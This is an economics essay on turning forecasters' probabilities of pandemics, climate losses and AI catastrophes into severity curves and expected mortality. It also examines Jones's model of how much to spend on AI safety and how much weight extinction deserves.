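The model covers only a world that still resembles today's, because past trends in income and health would not be a guide if AI transformed the economy or a disaster ended civilisation. The forecasts, however, cover every possible future, so someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2060 may think a pandemic in 2090 unlikely for that reason alone. To correct for this, Clancy estimated each group's probability that the world will no longer resemble today's by 2100. He added the chance of extinction from other causes to the chance that the world economy ever grows by more than 15% in a year. The total is 3.65% for superforecasters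 (0.9% plus 2.75%) and 30.1% for experts (5.1% plus 25%).

He then divided each pandemic forecast by the probability that today's world lasts until the forecast's date. For the 1% threshold and 2100, this gives

superforecasters: 4% / 0.962 = 4.16%

experts: 10.25% / 0.701 = 14.6%

The correction is rough, partly because the 25% comes from AI experts, not biosecurity experts. Dividing also overcorrects a little, because a pandemic could strike before the transformation. The correction is small only because these forecasters thought a transformation unlikely. Elsewhere in the model, Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that today's world ends, partly because other people expect advanced AI much sooner. At that rate, today's world would have only a 21% chance of lasting until 2100. If the biosecurity experts had held the same view, the correction would have raised their 1% for extinction to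 4.7% instead of 1.4%.

The next step converts probabilities by a date into probabilities per year. If P₁ is the probability by an earlier date, P₂ the probability by a later one and n the number of years between them, the yearly rate is

q = 1 − [(1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁)]^(1/n)

The experts' corrected figures are 1.26% by 2030 and 9.06% by 2050, so for the years between,

q = 1 − (0.9094 / 0.9874)^(1/20) = 0.41%

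Before 2030 their rate is 0.18%. The superforecasters' rate rises from 0.04% to 0.06%.

Clancy assumed that the risk jumps on a single date, 2038 for superforecasters and 2037 for experts, instead of rising gradually. A later jump leaves fewer years for the extra risk, so the rate after it has to be higher. With these dates, the rate is 0.08% for superforecasters and 0.58% for experts. (His text gives 0.53% for experts, but his tables use 0.58%. The choice between them changes the final mortality figure by only about 4%.) Any jump date from 2030 to about 2040 would give rates within a quarter of these.

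### Deaths per year

The last step is to estimate how many people these pandemics kill. For extinction, Clancy spread the 2100 forecast evenly over the dangerous period, assuming nobody can build such a virus before then. That gives an extinction risk of 0.00016% a year for superforecasters and 0.0229% for experts. He then calculated that 16% of the other pandemics must pass the 10% threshold to match the superforecasters' forecasts, and 12% to match the experts'.

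He fitted no curve. He simply assumed that pandemics that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and that those that kill between 10% and 99.9% kill 20% on average. Multiplying each yearly probability by its average severity gives yearly mortality in the dangerous period:

| Share of humanity killed | Assumed average | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: mortality | Experts: probability | Experts: mortality |
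|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | 2% | 0.067% | 0.0013% | 0.490% | 0.0098% |
| 10–99.9% | 20% | 0.0128% | 0.0026% | 0.0669% | 0.0134% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.00016% | 0.0002% | 0.0229% | 0.0229% |
| Total | | | 0.0041% | | 0.0460% |

Mortality before the dangerous period is 0.0020% for superforecasters and 0.0075% for experts, so the increases are 0.0021% and 0.0385%. Clancy equates the superforecasters' increase with one extra Covid-19-sized pandemic every 48 years, and the experts' with one every two and a half years.

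Extinction supplies only about 4% of the superforecasters' total (5% if one uses the rounded figures), but half of the experts'. The assumed averages therefore matter more for superforecasters. This illustration changes only the 20%:

| Average assumed for the 10–99.9% band | Extra mortality, superforecasters | Extra mortality, experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0015% | 0.034% |
| 20% (Clancy) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
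| 30% | 0.0027% | 0.043% |
| 50% | 0.0040% | 0.052% |
| 99.9% | 0.0072% | 0.075% |

None of these values would change the conclusion about deaths. In Clancy's main model, an extra year of science is worth having unless it adds more than about 0.15% to yearly mortality, and even the largest figure in the table is half of that. Choosing between superforecasters and experts changes extra mortality eighteenfold, a much bigger effect than the choice of average, but it doesn't change the conclusion either. Without any new danger, a dollar spent on science does as much good as $331 given to people who earn $50,000 a year. The superforecasters' risk lowers that to $326 and the experts' to $239.

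The conclusion can change if extinction counts for more than the deaths it causes. Clancy adds a separate term for the loss of everything that would have come after today's era. This term depends only on the extinction forecast, not on the 2% and 20% averages. With the experts' extinction risk, faster science does net harm if that future is worth more than 95 to 472 years of the world's present welfare, depending on how the model treats health. With the superforecasters' risk, the threshold is 19,000 to 91,000 years. One commenter on *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, Clancy's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a civilisation spread through space would pass even the higher figure within a century.

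### A test with three thresholds

The pandemic forecasts cover one more severity than the AI forecasts do, which is enough to test a power law. Under a single power law, the fall in probability from 10% to extinction would match the fall from 1% to 10%, so the superforecasters' answers for 2100 would imply an extinction probability of

0.85% × (0.85 / 4) = 0.18%

The superforecasters' median was 0.01%, 18 times lower than the power law gives. For the experts, the same calculation gives 1.6%, and they said 1%. A power law therefore roughly fits the experts' medians but fits the superforecasters' badly, because their exponent rises from 0.67 below the 10% threshold to 1.93 above it. Some of that change may come from the switch between questionnaires. But the superforecasters' AI forecasts could contain an equally sharp change, which two answers are too few to reveal.

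The pandemic forecasts also suggest that Clancy's guesses of 2% and 20% caused little error. Fitting a separate power law to each band gives averages of 2.9% and 19% for superforecasters and 3.3% and 30% for experts. With these averages, the two groups' estimates of extra mortality rise to 0.0023% and 0.0475%, about a tenth and a quarter above Clancy's figures.

### A survey with five thresholds

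Pindyck wanted to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. The US government was using a figure of about $40, which came from computer models of the climate and the economy. He objected that the equations linking temperature to economic loss had little evidence to support them and were almost useless for understanding catastrophes. So he asked experts directly about the losses, however they might come about.

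He searched for the most highly cited publications on climate change from the previous ten years and emailed 6,833 of their authors in spring 2016. About 1,000 replied. Many left questions blank or gave answers that made no sense. He removed them, along with people who had extreme views, which left 534. The central question was how likely climate change is, if governments take no further action, to make world GDP in 50 years at least 2% lower than it would otherwise be. He then asked the same question for 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. He added a sixth point himself, a probability of 1 that the loss is at least zero.

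Threshold questions confuse even some experts. Some respondents gave higher probabilities to larger losses, which is impossible if each answer is the probability of losing at least that much. Where these answers added up to less than 1, Pindyck assumed that the person had given the probability of each band of losses, and summed them to get exceedance probabilities. He dropped the other inconsistent responses. Pindyck (2016), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, reports that people had more trouble when the questions began with the worst outcome, although a leading specialist in expert surveys recommends that order.

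Pindyck fitted three curves to each respondent's answers: a thin-tailed gamma curve, a fat-tailed Fréchet curve, and a lognormal curve, whose tail lies between the two. A loss can't exceed 100% of GDP, so he first converted each loss z into −ln(1 − z), which has no upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb's conversion for war deaths works the same way. Each curve had only two parameters to match six points, so a good fit wasn't guaranteed, but nearly all the fits explained more than 90% of the variation in a respondent's answers.

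He also tried a generalized Pareto curve, a relative of the power law, but dropped it because it fitted the pooled answers about half as well as the others. It had been the best of three curves in a pilot with 11 experts, but its exponent there was 29, which made its tail extremely thin.

To turn the curve into a price, Pindyck asked how slowly emissions would have to grow, or how fast they would have to fall, to rule out a loss of 20% or more. The social cost of carbon is the present value of the avoided losses divided by the discounted total of the emission cuts. In his example, the avoided losses are worth $89 trillion and the cuts come to 1.1 trillion tons, so the social cost is $81 per ton.

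| Whose answers, and how he fitted them | Gamma | Lognormal | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 people, one curve each, results averaged | $272 | $296 | $303 |
| 534 people, one curve for all | $209 | $278 | $295 |
| 409 people, after removing more outliers | $147 | $217 | $243 |
| 230 people confident in their probabilities | $108 | $135 | $138 |
| 212 confident people, after removing more outliers | $67 | $84 | $86 |

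Pindyck estimates $200 a ton or more for the full sample, and $80 to $100 for confident experts without the outliers. Changing the curve raises the result by at most about two-thirds, while changing the sample can cut it by more than two-thirds.

The sample matters so much because the price depends on the estimated chance of very large losses, and most of that estimate comes from a minority of respondents. The confident experts gave about the same most likely loss as everyone else but usually assigned lower probabilities to extreme losses. They may know more, but the survey contains no evidence of this, and Pindyck leaves readers to decide whose expertise counts. He also notes that the full sample's figure could be too high, because random errors tend to inflate small probabilities and people with strong views may have been more willing to reply.

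### One curve per person

Fitting a curve to each person before averaging makes the choice of curve less important. In the table, switching from the gamma to the Fréchet curve raises the result by 11% when each person has a separate curve and by 41% when a single curve is fitted to everyone. For economists alone, the increases are 32% ($153 to $203) and 134% ($149 to $348). This is probably because one person's answers usually lie close to a smooth curve, so all three families give similar results for that person. An average of several hundred different curves may not resemble any of the families, so their results can differ more.

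In the pooled fit, some results also depend on the choice of curve more than others. The expected loss of GDP is 13.9% with the gamma curve and 16.0% with the Fréchet, which is 15% higher. But switching from the gamma to the Fréchet raises the part of the expected loss that would be avoided if losses of 20% or more were impossible by 41%, and the price of carbon rises with it. The choice of curve therefore matters less for estimating expected mortality from AI than for valuing a policy that prevents only the worst disasters.

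Separate curves also preserve the disagreement among respondents, which a single group curve could not show. With the discount rate fixed at 3%, the answers of about a third of Pindyck's respondents implied a social cost of carbon below $100, while those of a few implied one above $1,000.

The two economists also combined individual answers differently. Clancy used medians, while Pindyck's pooled fit in effect uses means. When everyone answers the same questions, the curve that minimizes the squared errors across all answers is also the one that best fits the mean answers at each threshold. Pindyck printed all 11 experts' answers to the pilot survey, which show how far apart means and medians can be. He reports the means, and the medians here are calculated from the individual answers.

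| Loss of GDP in 50 years | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2% | 68% | 80% |
| At least 5% | 37% | 30% |
| At least 10% | 14% | 5% |
| At least 20% | 5.6% | 2% |
| At least 50% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

In the bottom row of the table, the mean is about nine times the median. One expert, who gave a 10% chance of losing half of GDP, accounts for more than half of that mean. The means also imply a heavier tail, with a 31% chance that a loss of at least 20% reaches 50%, compared with 10% for the medians. The AI forecasts are probably similar, since a few participants with very high estimates also pull up the mean for extinction. Excluding the highest answers as outliers would remove much of the estimated risk, so an economist should show the results with and without them.

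Working person by person would also have avoided a problem Clancy had when modelling a pessimistic expert. He read forecasts near the 90th percentile off separate charts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, getting 5%, 10% and 25%. The implied yearly risk started at about 0.75%, fell to 0.34% and then rose to 0.64%, which didn't fit his model of a single jump. But different people may have been near the 90th percentile on each chart, so perhaps no single expert's forecasts followed this pattern.

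### Applying the methods to AI

No published economic model appears to have fitted a severity distribution to forecasters' answers about AI. Clancy left AI out because companies drive its progress and he was studying academic science. A reader of his forum summary asked about the omission, given that the tournament's forecasters had rated AI as the greater danger.

The closest earlier attempts are each incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues describe an insurance model that needs a distribution of losses and propose a way to estimate one, but not from forecasts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives each AI scenario a single loss in dollars. For a scenario in which almost everyone dies, it averages the results of two methods, and one input is Posner's earlier calculation that human extinction would cost $600 trillion. Spread over 8 billion people, that is $75,000 a life, less than 1% of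 the $10 million that Jones uses. For a shutdown of AI that disrupts the economy for decades, the *Playbook* assumes a loss of $16.7 trillion, by analogy with the Great Depression. Saeri and colleagues collected a whole distribution from each expert and published their data, so an economist could fit a curve for each person. But their top level is open-ended, so it doesn't distinguish the loss of a tenth of humanity from extinction.

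Clancy's conversion to yearly rates works for AI without any changes. This illustration applies it to the tournament's medians and borrows his 20% average for catastrophes with survivors:

| Yearly figure | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.0014% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Expected mortality, superforecasters | 0.0003% | 0.0084% | 0.011% |
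| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.050% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.0029% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Expected mortality, AI experts | 0.012% | 0.091% | 0.062% |

Some of this is hard to see in the dated forecasts. After 2050, the superforecasters' estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe falls, but their estimate for extinction rises almost fivefold. Extinction then accounts for about three-fifths of their expected mortality from AI, compared with 4% for engineered pandemics. The 20% average still matters, and it may be too low for AI, since past wars and epidemics suggest 26% to 34%. Raising it to 50% would increase expected mortality by 57% in the superforecasters' forecasts after 2050 and by 61% in the experts' forecasts for 2030 to 2050.

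An economist modeling AI should not reuse Clancy's correction for a transformed world, which removes the futures in which AI remakes the economy. Most of the danger from AI lies in those futures, so the economist needs forecasts that assume powerful AI arrives.

Pindyck stopped his curves at a 99% loss, which is reasonable for GDP but would leave out human extinction, so an economist using them for AI would have to add that probability separately, as Clancy did. Pindyck's larger advantage was that he asked more questions. If a forecaster has given only two answers about AI, there are too few to test a curve. Suppose a survey asked each person for the probability that AI kills at least 10%, 20%, 50% and 90% of humanity, and for the probability of extinction. The answers for 10% and extinction would fix the total probability of disasters with survivors. The other three answers could then be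 used to fit a two-parameter curve for how severe those disasters are. That is one more answer than the curve needs, so the economist could see when the curve was wrong.

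## How the severity assumption changes the answer about AI risk spending

In Jones's model of AI safety spending, the only danger is extinction about ten years from now, and the person choosing the budget cares only about her own survival. An economist can therefore replace the extinction risk with expected mortality and see how the best budget depends on which curve is drawn through a forecaster's two answers.

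### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a typical person gives up a share s of her income for ten years to make AI safer. At the best budget, one more dollar costs her as much in lost consumption as it gains her in expected life. This is the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Here u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption now, and −δ′(x) is the fall in extinction risk from a little more spending x. V is the value of the life she will have left if she survives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Rearranged, the condition says that

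s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses figures he considers low (an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption) and calculates that spending on AI risk should be 1.8% of GDP.

His full calculation is more specific about what money can buy. Half of the risk is impossible to remove. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the rest, so it cuts a 1% risk to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP halves the removable part again. Ten years of spending at share s adds up to 10s years of GDP. If p is the risk without any spending, the remaining risk is

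p × [0.5 + 0.5 × 2^(−10s)]

The 180 years of consumption are the value of life for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. When the danger arrives she will have 30 years left, which brings the value down to 180 × 30/40 = 135, and discounting at 1% a year reduces it to 122. Jones also sets relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, at 2. With p in percent, the first-order condition becomes

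2^(10s) = 4.23 × p × (1 − s)²

The 4.23 is 0.5 × 1% × 122 × 10 × ln 2. As s increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so there is at most one solution. For a risk of 1%, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP, since 2^1.58 and 4.23 × 0.842² are both about 3.0. For a risk of 0.5%, it is 8.3%. If the risk is below about 0.24%, the best budget is zero.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other inputs. The budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs.

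### From extinction risk to expected mortality

For a selfish person, p is her own chance of dying, which equals expected mortality if deaths are random. Jones reasons this way when he compares AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people and led Americans to give up about 4% of GDP.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the same conversion. They put the chance of a nuclear, biological or AI catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people at 1.85% over ten years. In a world of 9 billion people, each person's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. This is a lower bound because it uses the minimum death toll, as does the estimate that assumes every AI catastrophe kills just a tenth of humanity.

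The substitution also works only if survivors live about as well as before and safety spending reduces disasters of every size by the same proportion. If spending prevented takeovers but not accidents, an economist would have to model the two separately.

The table gives illustrative solutions to the condition, using the 2022 tournament's median forecasts for 2100. The rows differ only in the assumption about catastrophes with survivors.

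| Catastrophes with survivors | Superforecasters: mortality | Superforecasters: budget | AI experts: mortality | AI experts: budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (extinction only) | 0.380% | 5.3% of GDP | 3.00% | 27.4% of GDP |
| Each kills a tenth of humanity | 0.555% | 9.5% | 3.90% | 30.1% |
| Capped power law | 0.877% | 14.4% | 5.72% | 34.0% |
| Each kills almost everyone | 2.130% | 23.9% | 12.00% | 41.3% |

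For the power law with the superforecasters' figures, the condition is

2^(10s) = 4.23 × 0.877 × (1 − s)² = 3.71 × (1 − s)²

At s = 14.4%, both sides are about 2.7.

The superforecasters' probabilities imply a budget of about 5% of GDP if only extinction is counted, and between 9% and 24% if the other catastrophes are included. The exponential curve, which passes through the same two answers as the power law, gives 17%. If survivable AI catastrophes resemble past wars and epidemics, the budget is between 14% and 16%. The experts' budgets vary proportionally less, because each further halving of the removable risk costs another year's GDP, and people who already give up a third of their income are reluctant to give up more.

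These budgets show how sensitive the model is and aren't recommendations. The forecasts cover the period to 2100, while the model assumes the danger arrives after ten years. With the yearly rates calculated earlier for 2030 to 2050, expected mortality over one decade is about 0.08% for superforecasters and 0.9% for AI experts. The same condition then gives budgets of zero for superforecasters and about 15% of GDP for AI experts.

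### A mismatch of time units

There is a more serious reason not to take the budgets literally. At a risk of 1%, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, and with a life worth 122 years of consumption, that is worth only

0.33% × 122 = 0.41 years

So the supposedly best budget costs almost four times what it gains. It is also more than twice the 60% of one year's GDP that Jones says people would pay to remove all of the removable risk.

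The trouble is that the model measures a life in years of consumption but measures the sacrifice in periods of ten years. Giving up 15.8% of income for a decade enters the condition as if it cost 15.8% of a single year's income. Jones kept the formula in his August 2025 slides. Counting all ten years of the cost divides the right side by ten:

2^(10s) = 0.423 × p × (1 − s)²

Now spending is worthwhile only if p is above about 2.4%, and the best budget for a 1% risk is zero.

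That zero depends on the assumption that even the first dollars buy little safety. Under the simpler formula, with an elasticity of 0.01, the first dollars are far more effective. This formula needs the same correction, because 180 years of consumption is 18 ten-year periods, so the budget falls from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%. The next table gives illustrative corrected budgets under both assumptions.

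| Catastrophes with survivors | Superforecasters: a year's GDP halves removable risk | Superforecasters: elasticity of 0.01 | AI experts: a year's GDP halves removable risk | AI experts: elasticity of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (extinction only) | 0 | 0.07% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Each kills a tenth of humanity | 0 | 0.10% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Capped power law | 0 | 0.16% | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| Each kills almost everyone | 0 | 0.38% | 17.8% | 2.1% |

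After the correction, severity matters more for the experts. Under the halving assumption, their budget now varies by a factor of more than six, up from 1.5. With a constant elasticity, the budget is nearly proportional to expected mortality, so uncertainty about the curve makes the budget almost as uncertain as expected mortality. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so the superforecasters' budgets in that column range from about $21 billion to almost $120 billion a year.

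The correction doesn't change Jones's starting point, that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give an exact figure for spending but that the right one is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The corrected model supports him if early safety spending is effective, which the forecasts don't cover.

### Extra weight on extinction

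Anyone who values future generations will give extinction extra weight. In one version of the model, Jones adds the welfare of a single future generation as large as the present one, and the budget for a 1% risk rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. To reproduce the 29.5%, we have to value each future life at 360 years of consumption, compared with 135 for a person alive when the danger arrives. The extra loss from extinction is therefore 360/135, or 2.67, times the loss of everyone then living.

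In his model every catastrophe is extinction, so he can add this loss to the value of life. With a full severity distribution, it belongs only to extinction:

weighted loss = expected mortality + w × S(1)

The weight w is the value of the lost future, measured in multiples of the present population. It is zero for someone who cares only about people alive today, and 2.67 in Jones's example. It could be in the thousands for someone who hopes humanity will last for a very long time.

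This example uses the 2026 expert panel's estimate of a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and assumes that the average catastrophe with survivors kills 28% of humanity, as under the capped power law. The extinction ratios come from the tournament's answers for 2050.

| Extinction ratio | Weighted loss, w = 0 | w = 2.67 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 (best-scoring superforecasters) | 0.57% | 0.59% | 1.4% |
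| 0.04 (all superforecasters) | 0.62% | 0.83% | 8.6% |
| 0.22 (AI experts) | 0.88% | 2.05% | 44.9% |

For the middle row, expected mortality is 2% × (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.28) = 0.62%, and the chance of extinction is 2% × 0.04 = 0.08%. If w is 100, the weighted loss is 0.62% + 100 × 0.08% = 8.6%.

When only present people count, moving from the lowest ratio to the highest raises the loss by about half. With one future generation it rises three and a half times, and with a weight of 100 it rises more than thirtyfold. At high weights, the result depends almost entirely on the extinction ratio and hardly at all on the shape of the curve between the two answers. The forecasts leave that ratio very uncertain.

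The weight also changes which policies look worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges that would help civilisation recover from a catastrophe. A refuge for a few thousand people could turn extinction into a disaster that kills 99.9999% of humanity. A selfish taxpayer would pay almost nothing for the refuge because it would barely change expected mortality. Someone with a high w might pay a great deal.

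Shulman and Thornley don't think a democratic government should set w very high on its citizens' behalf. They argue that an enormous weight would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in existential risk, and that most people don't care that much whether future generations exist. They would base ordinary policy on the lives of present people, and have governments build things like refuges when citizens are willing to pay for them.

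### Whether extinction is worth the sum of individual lives

Setting w to zero is not neutral either, because it values extinction as exactly the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier tests that assumption using US spending on asteroid deflection.

By her generous estimate, the programme has cost $3 billion. She guesses that it has halved the risk, which lowers the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million Americans, the implied value of a life is

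$3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) = about $0.74 million

This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a person with 30 years left to live. Even under his original condition, valuing a life at a tenth as much would cut the budget for a 1% risk to zero.

The comparison is only suggestive evidence of how bad people think extinction would be. About two-fifths of the asteroid risk in Chevalier's calculation comes from smaller strikes that hit the United States. She also assumes that each dollar bought the same amount of safety. Asteroid defence protects every country, so each government has a reason to let others pay, which would keep spending low even if people thought extinction would be terrible. Her own explanations are that people may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or that they may be unable to judge very small probabilities. In a 2023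 survey she cites, only 9% of Americans said NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) adds the objection that the small group of officials who decide how much to spend on asteroids is unlikely to include the most risk-averse members of society. If a government adds up everyone's welfare, those risk-averse people can have a large effect on how bad it judges a shared catastrophe to be, even though they are few.

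If extinction is less bad than the sum of individual deaths, w is negative. At w = −0.5, for example, extinction would be half as bad as that sum.

Martin and Pindyck point out that the $10 million figure measures what people pay for small changes in their risk of death, and that people might pay much more per unit of risk to avoid a large risk. This matters little at the superforecasters' 0.9%, but more at the AI experts' upper limit of 12%.

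### When severity means lost consumption

Economists who study climate change and financial crises usually measure a disaster by the share of consumption it destroys, and assume that everyone survives. Reinterpreting a severity distribution for AI deaths as a distribution of consumption losses usually gives an infinite expected welfare loss when relative risk aversion is 2.

The reason is that utility is then −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of today's. Losing a share x of consumption costs

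1/(1 − x) − 1 = x/(1 − x)

Utility falls by 1 when consumption falls by half, by 9 when it falls by 90%, by 99 when it falls by 99%, and by an infinite amount when it falls to zero. Any positive probability of losing all consumption therefore makes the expected loss of utility infinite. Millner notes that this holds for every relative risk aversion of 1 or more.

The expected loss can be infinite even if losing exactly everything has zero probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster, and its size is spread evenly between 90% and 100% of consumption:

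| Share of consumption lost | Probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 0.9% | 0.22 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.23 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.009% | 0.23 |

Each row is a tenth as likely as the one above but about ten times as bad. The rows go on forever, and each adds about 0.23, so the sum grows without limit. This happens with any distribution whose density (the probability per unit of severity) stays positive right up to a total loss.

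This rules out most of the curves fitted to the forecasts. The capped power law places probability mass at a total loss. The truncated power law doesn't, but its density there is still positive. Cirillo and Taleb's conversion also gives an infinite result. The curve that Martin and Pindyck use for pandemics is an exception if β is above 1, because its density then falls to zero at a total loss. With β at 19, as in the earlier example, the expected cost is 1/18, or 5.6%.

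Weitzman showed how easily such infinities arise with what he called the "dismal theorem". He asked how much consumption people would give up today to have one more unit for certain in the distant future. Suppose future growth follows a normal distribution whose width has to be estimated from limited data. Because of the tail fattening described earlier, the probability of very bad outcomes then follows a power law. As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially, which eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so people would give up an unlimited amount. Nordhaus (2010) summarises the conditions as fat tails combined with strong risk aversion.

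In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2013) called the infinite answer "absurd" because no society would pay an infinite price to avoid emitting one unit of carbon. He concluded that something must be wrong with the model, but he still valued the theorem as a warning against ignoring the tail. Economists can remove the infinity in several ways.

One way to keep the loss finite is to set a minimum level of consumption and treat anything below it as death. Weitzman derives this minimum from the value of life. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and a life worth 100 times current consumption, the minimum is 1/101, or about 1% of today's level. A total loss then counts as 100 instead of infinity. In the example of a 1% chance spread between 90% and 100%, the expected loss is 0.32, rising to 0.55 if a life is worth 1,000 times current consumption. But adding the superforecasters'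 0.38% as the probability of exactly total loss contributes 0.38 in the first case and 3.8 in the second. Weitzman warned that removing the infinity can leave an answer that depends on a number nobody knows well, in this case the value of life.

Another remedy is to change the utility function so that even zero consumption causes only a finite loss of utility. Millner favours a function in which risk aversion fades as consumption approaches zero. Very unlikely outcomes then no longer dominate the choice between policies. An economist still has to decide how bad zero consumption is, and in Millner's example, changing one parameter can change the value of an extra unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million.

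A third approach is to cut off the distribution, as Pindyck did at a 99% loss of GDP. This gives a finite answer, but moving the cutoff to 99.9% would include another row of the table.

Millner calls it "manifestly absurd" to model consumption falling to zero without any change in population. He suggests measuring total welfare as the number of people alive times the amount their average welfare exceeds some minimum. In a disaster that leaves almost nothing to consume, few people are alive, so the total usually stays finite. Measuring severity in deaths avoids the problem more directly. Each death counts as a large but finite loss, so the largest possible loss is that amount times the number of people.

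### The extinction ratio at which a decision flips

An economist can also run a break-even test on the extinction ratio, to see when uncertainty about it matters for a decision. Suppose a safety programme costs k dollars per person and removes a share g of the risk at every severity. Let v be the value of a life, C the chance of a catastrophe, r the extinction ratio and m the average share of humanity killed when some people survive. The programme breaks even when

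k = g × v × C × [r + (1 − r) × m + w × r]

Solving for r gives the ratio at which the decision flips:

r* = [k / (g × v × C) − m] / (1 − m + w)

The programme is worth its cost if the true ratio is above r*. If r* is negative, the programme is worth its cost at any ratio, and if r* is above 1, it is not worth its cost at any ratio.

For example, a programme might have a one-time cost of $8,000 per person and remove a tenth of the risk. If each life is valued at $10 million and the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is 2%, the expert panel's figure, then g × v × C is 0.1 × $10 million × 0.02 = $20,000. The first term is therefore $8,000 / $20,000 = 0.4. The table gives the break-even ratios.

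| Average share killed when some survive | w = 0 | w = 2.67 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.084 | 0.003 |
| 28% | 0.17 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| 50% | passes at any ratio | passes at any ratio | passes at any ratio |

If only present people count and the average survivable catastrophe kills 28% of humanity, the programme passes with the AI experts' 2050 ratio of 0.22 but fails with the superforecasters' 0.04. Adding one future generation lowers the break-even ratio to 0.035, so the programme just passes with the superforecasters' ratio too. With a weight of 100, it passes even with the tournament's lowest 2050 ratio, 0.004. If the average survivable catastrophe kills half of humanity, the programme passes whatever the ratio is.

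The dispute may not matter for cheaper or more expensive programmes either. When only present people count, a programme that removes a tenth of this risk is worthwhile at any ratio if it costs less than $2,000 per person, and at no ratio if it costs more than $20,000 per person.

The same test works for the decision whether to build powerful AI at all. In his 2024 paper, Jones asked what one-time risk of death people should accept in return for growth of 10% a year. With a relative risk aversion of 2 or 3 the answer was 2% or less. As an illustration, take 2% as the limit and the expert panel's 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and assume again that the average survivable catastrophe kills 28% of humanity. Expected mortality reaches the limit when

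r = (2%/5% − 0.28) / 0.72 = 0.17

The superforecasters' ratio for 2100 was 0.18, so going ahead would be slightly too dangerous. It would be acceptable at the best-scoring superforecasters' ratio of 0.05.

Other assumptions about the benefits make the extinction ratio irrelevant. Jones found that people with a relative risk aversion of 1 should accept a 33% risk. If AI also halved death rates from other causes, even people with a risk aversion of 3 should accept 25%. Expected mortality can't exceed the 5% chance of a catastrophe, so both groups would go ahead with AI at any extinction ratio. Growiec and Prettner also found that the answer depends on whether the benefits of wealth level off. If they do, a planner who can't eliminate the extinction risk may prefer not to develop the technology. If the benefits keep growing without limit, they can outweigh the risk.
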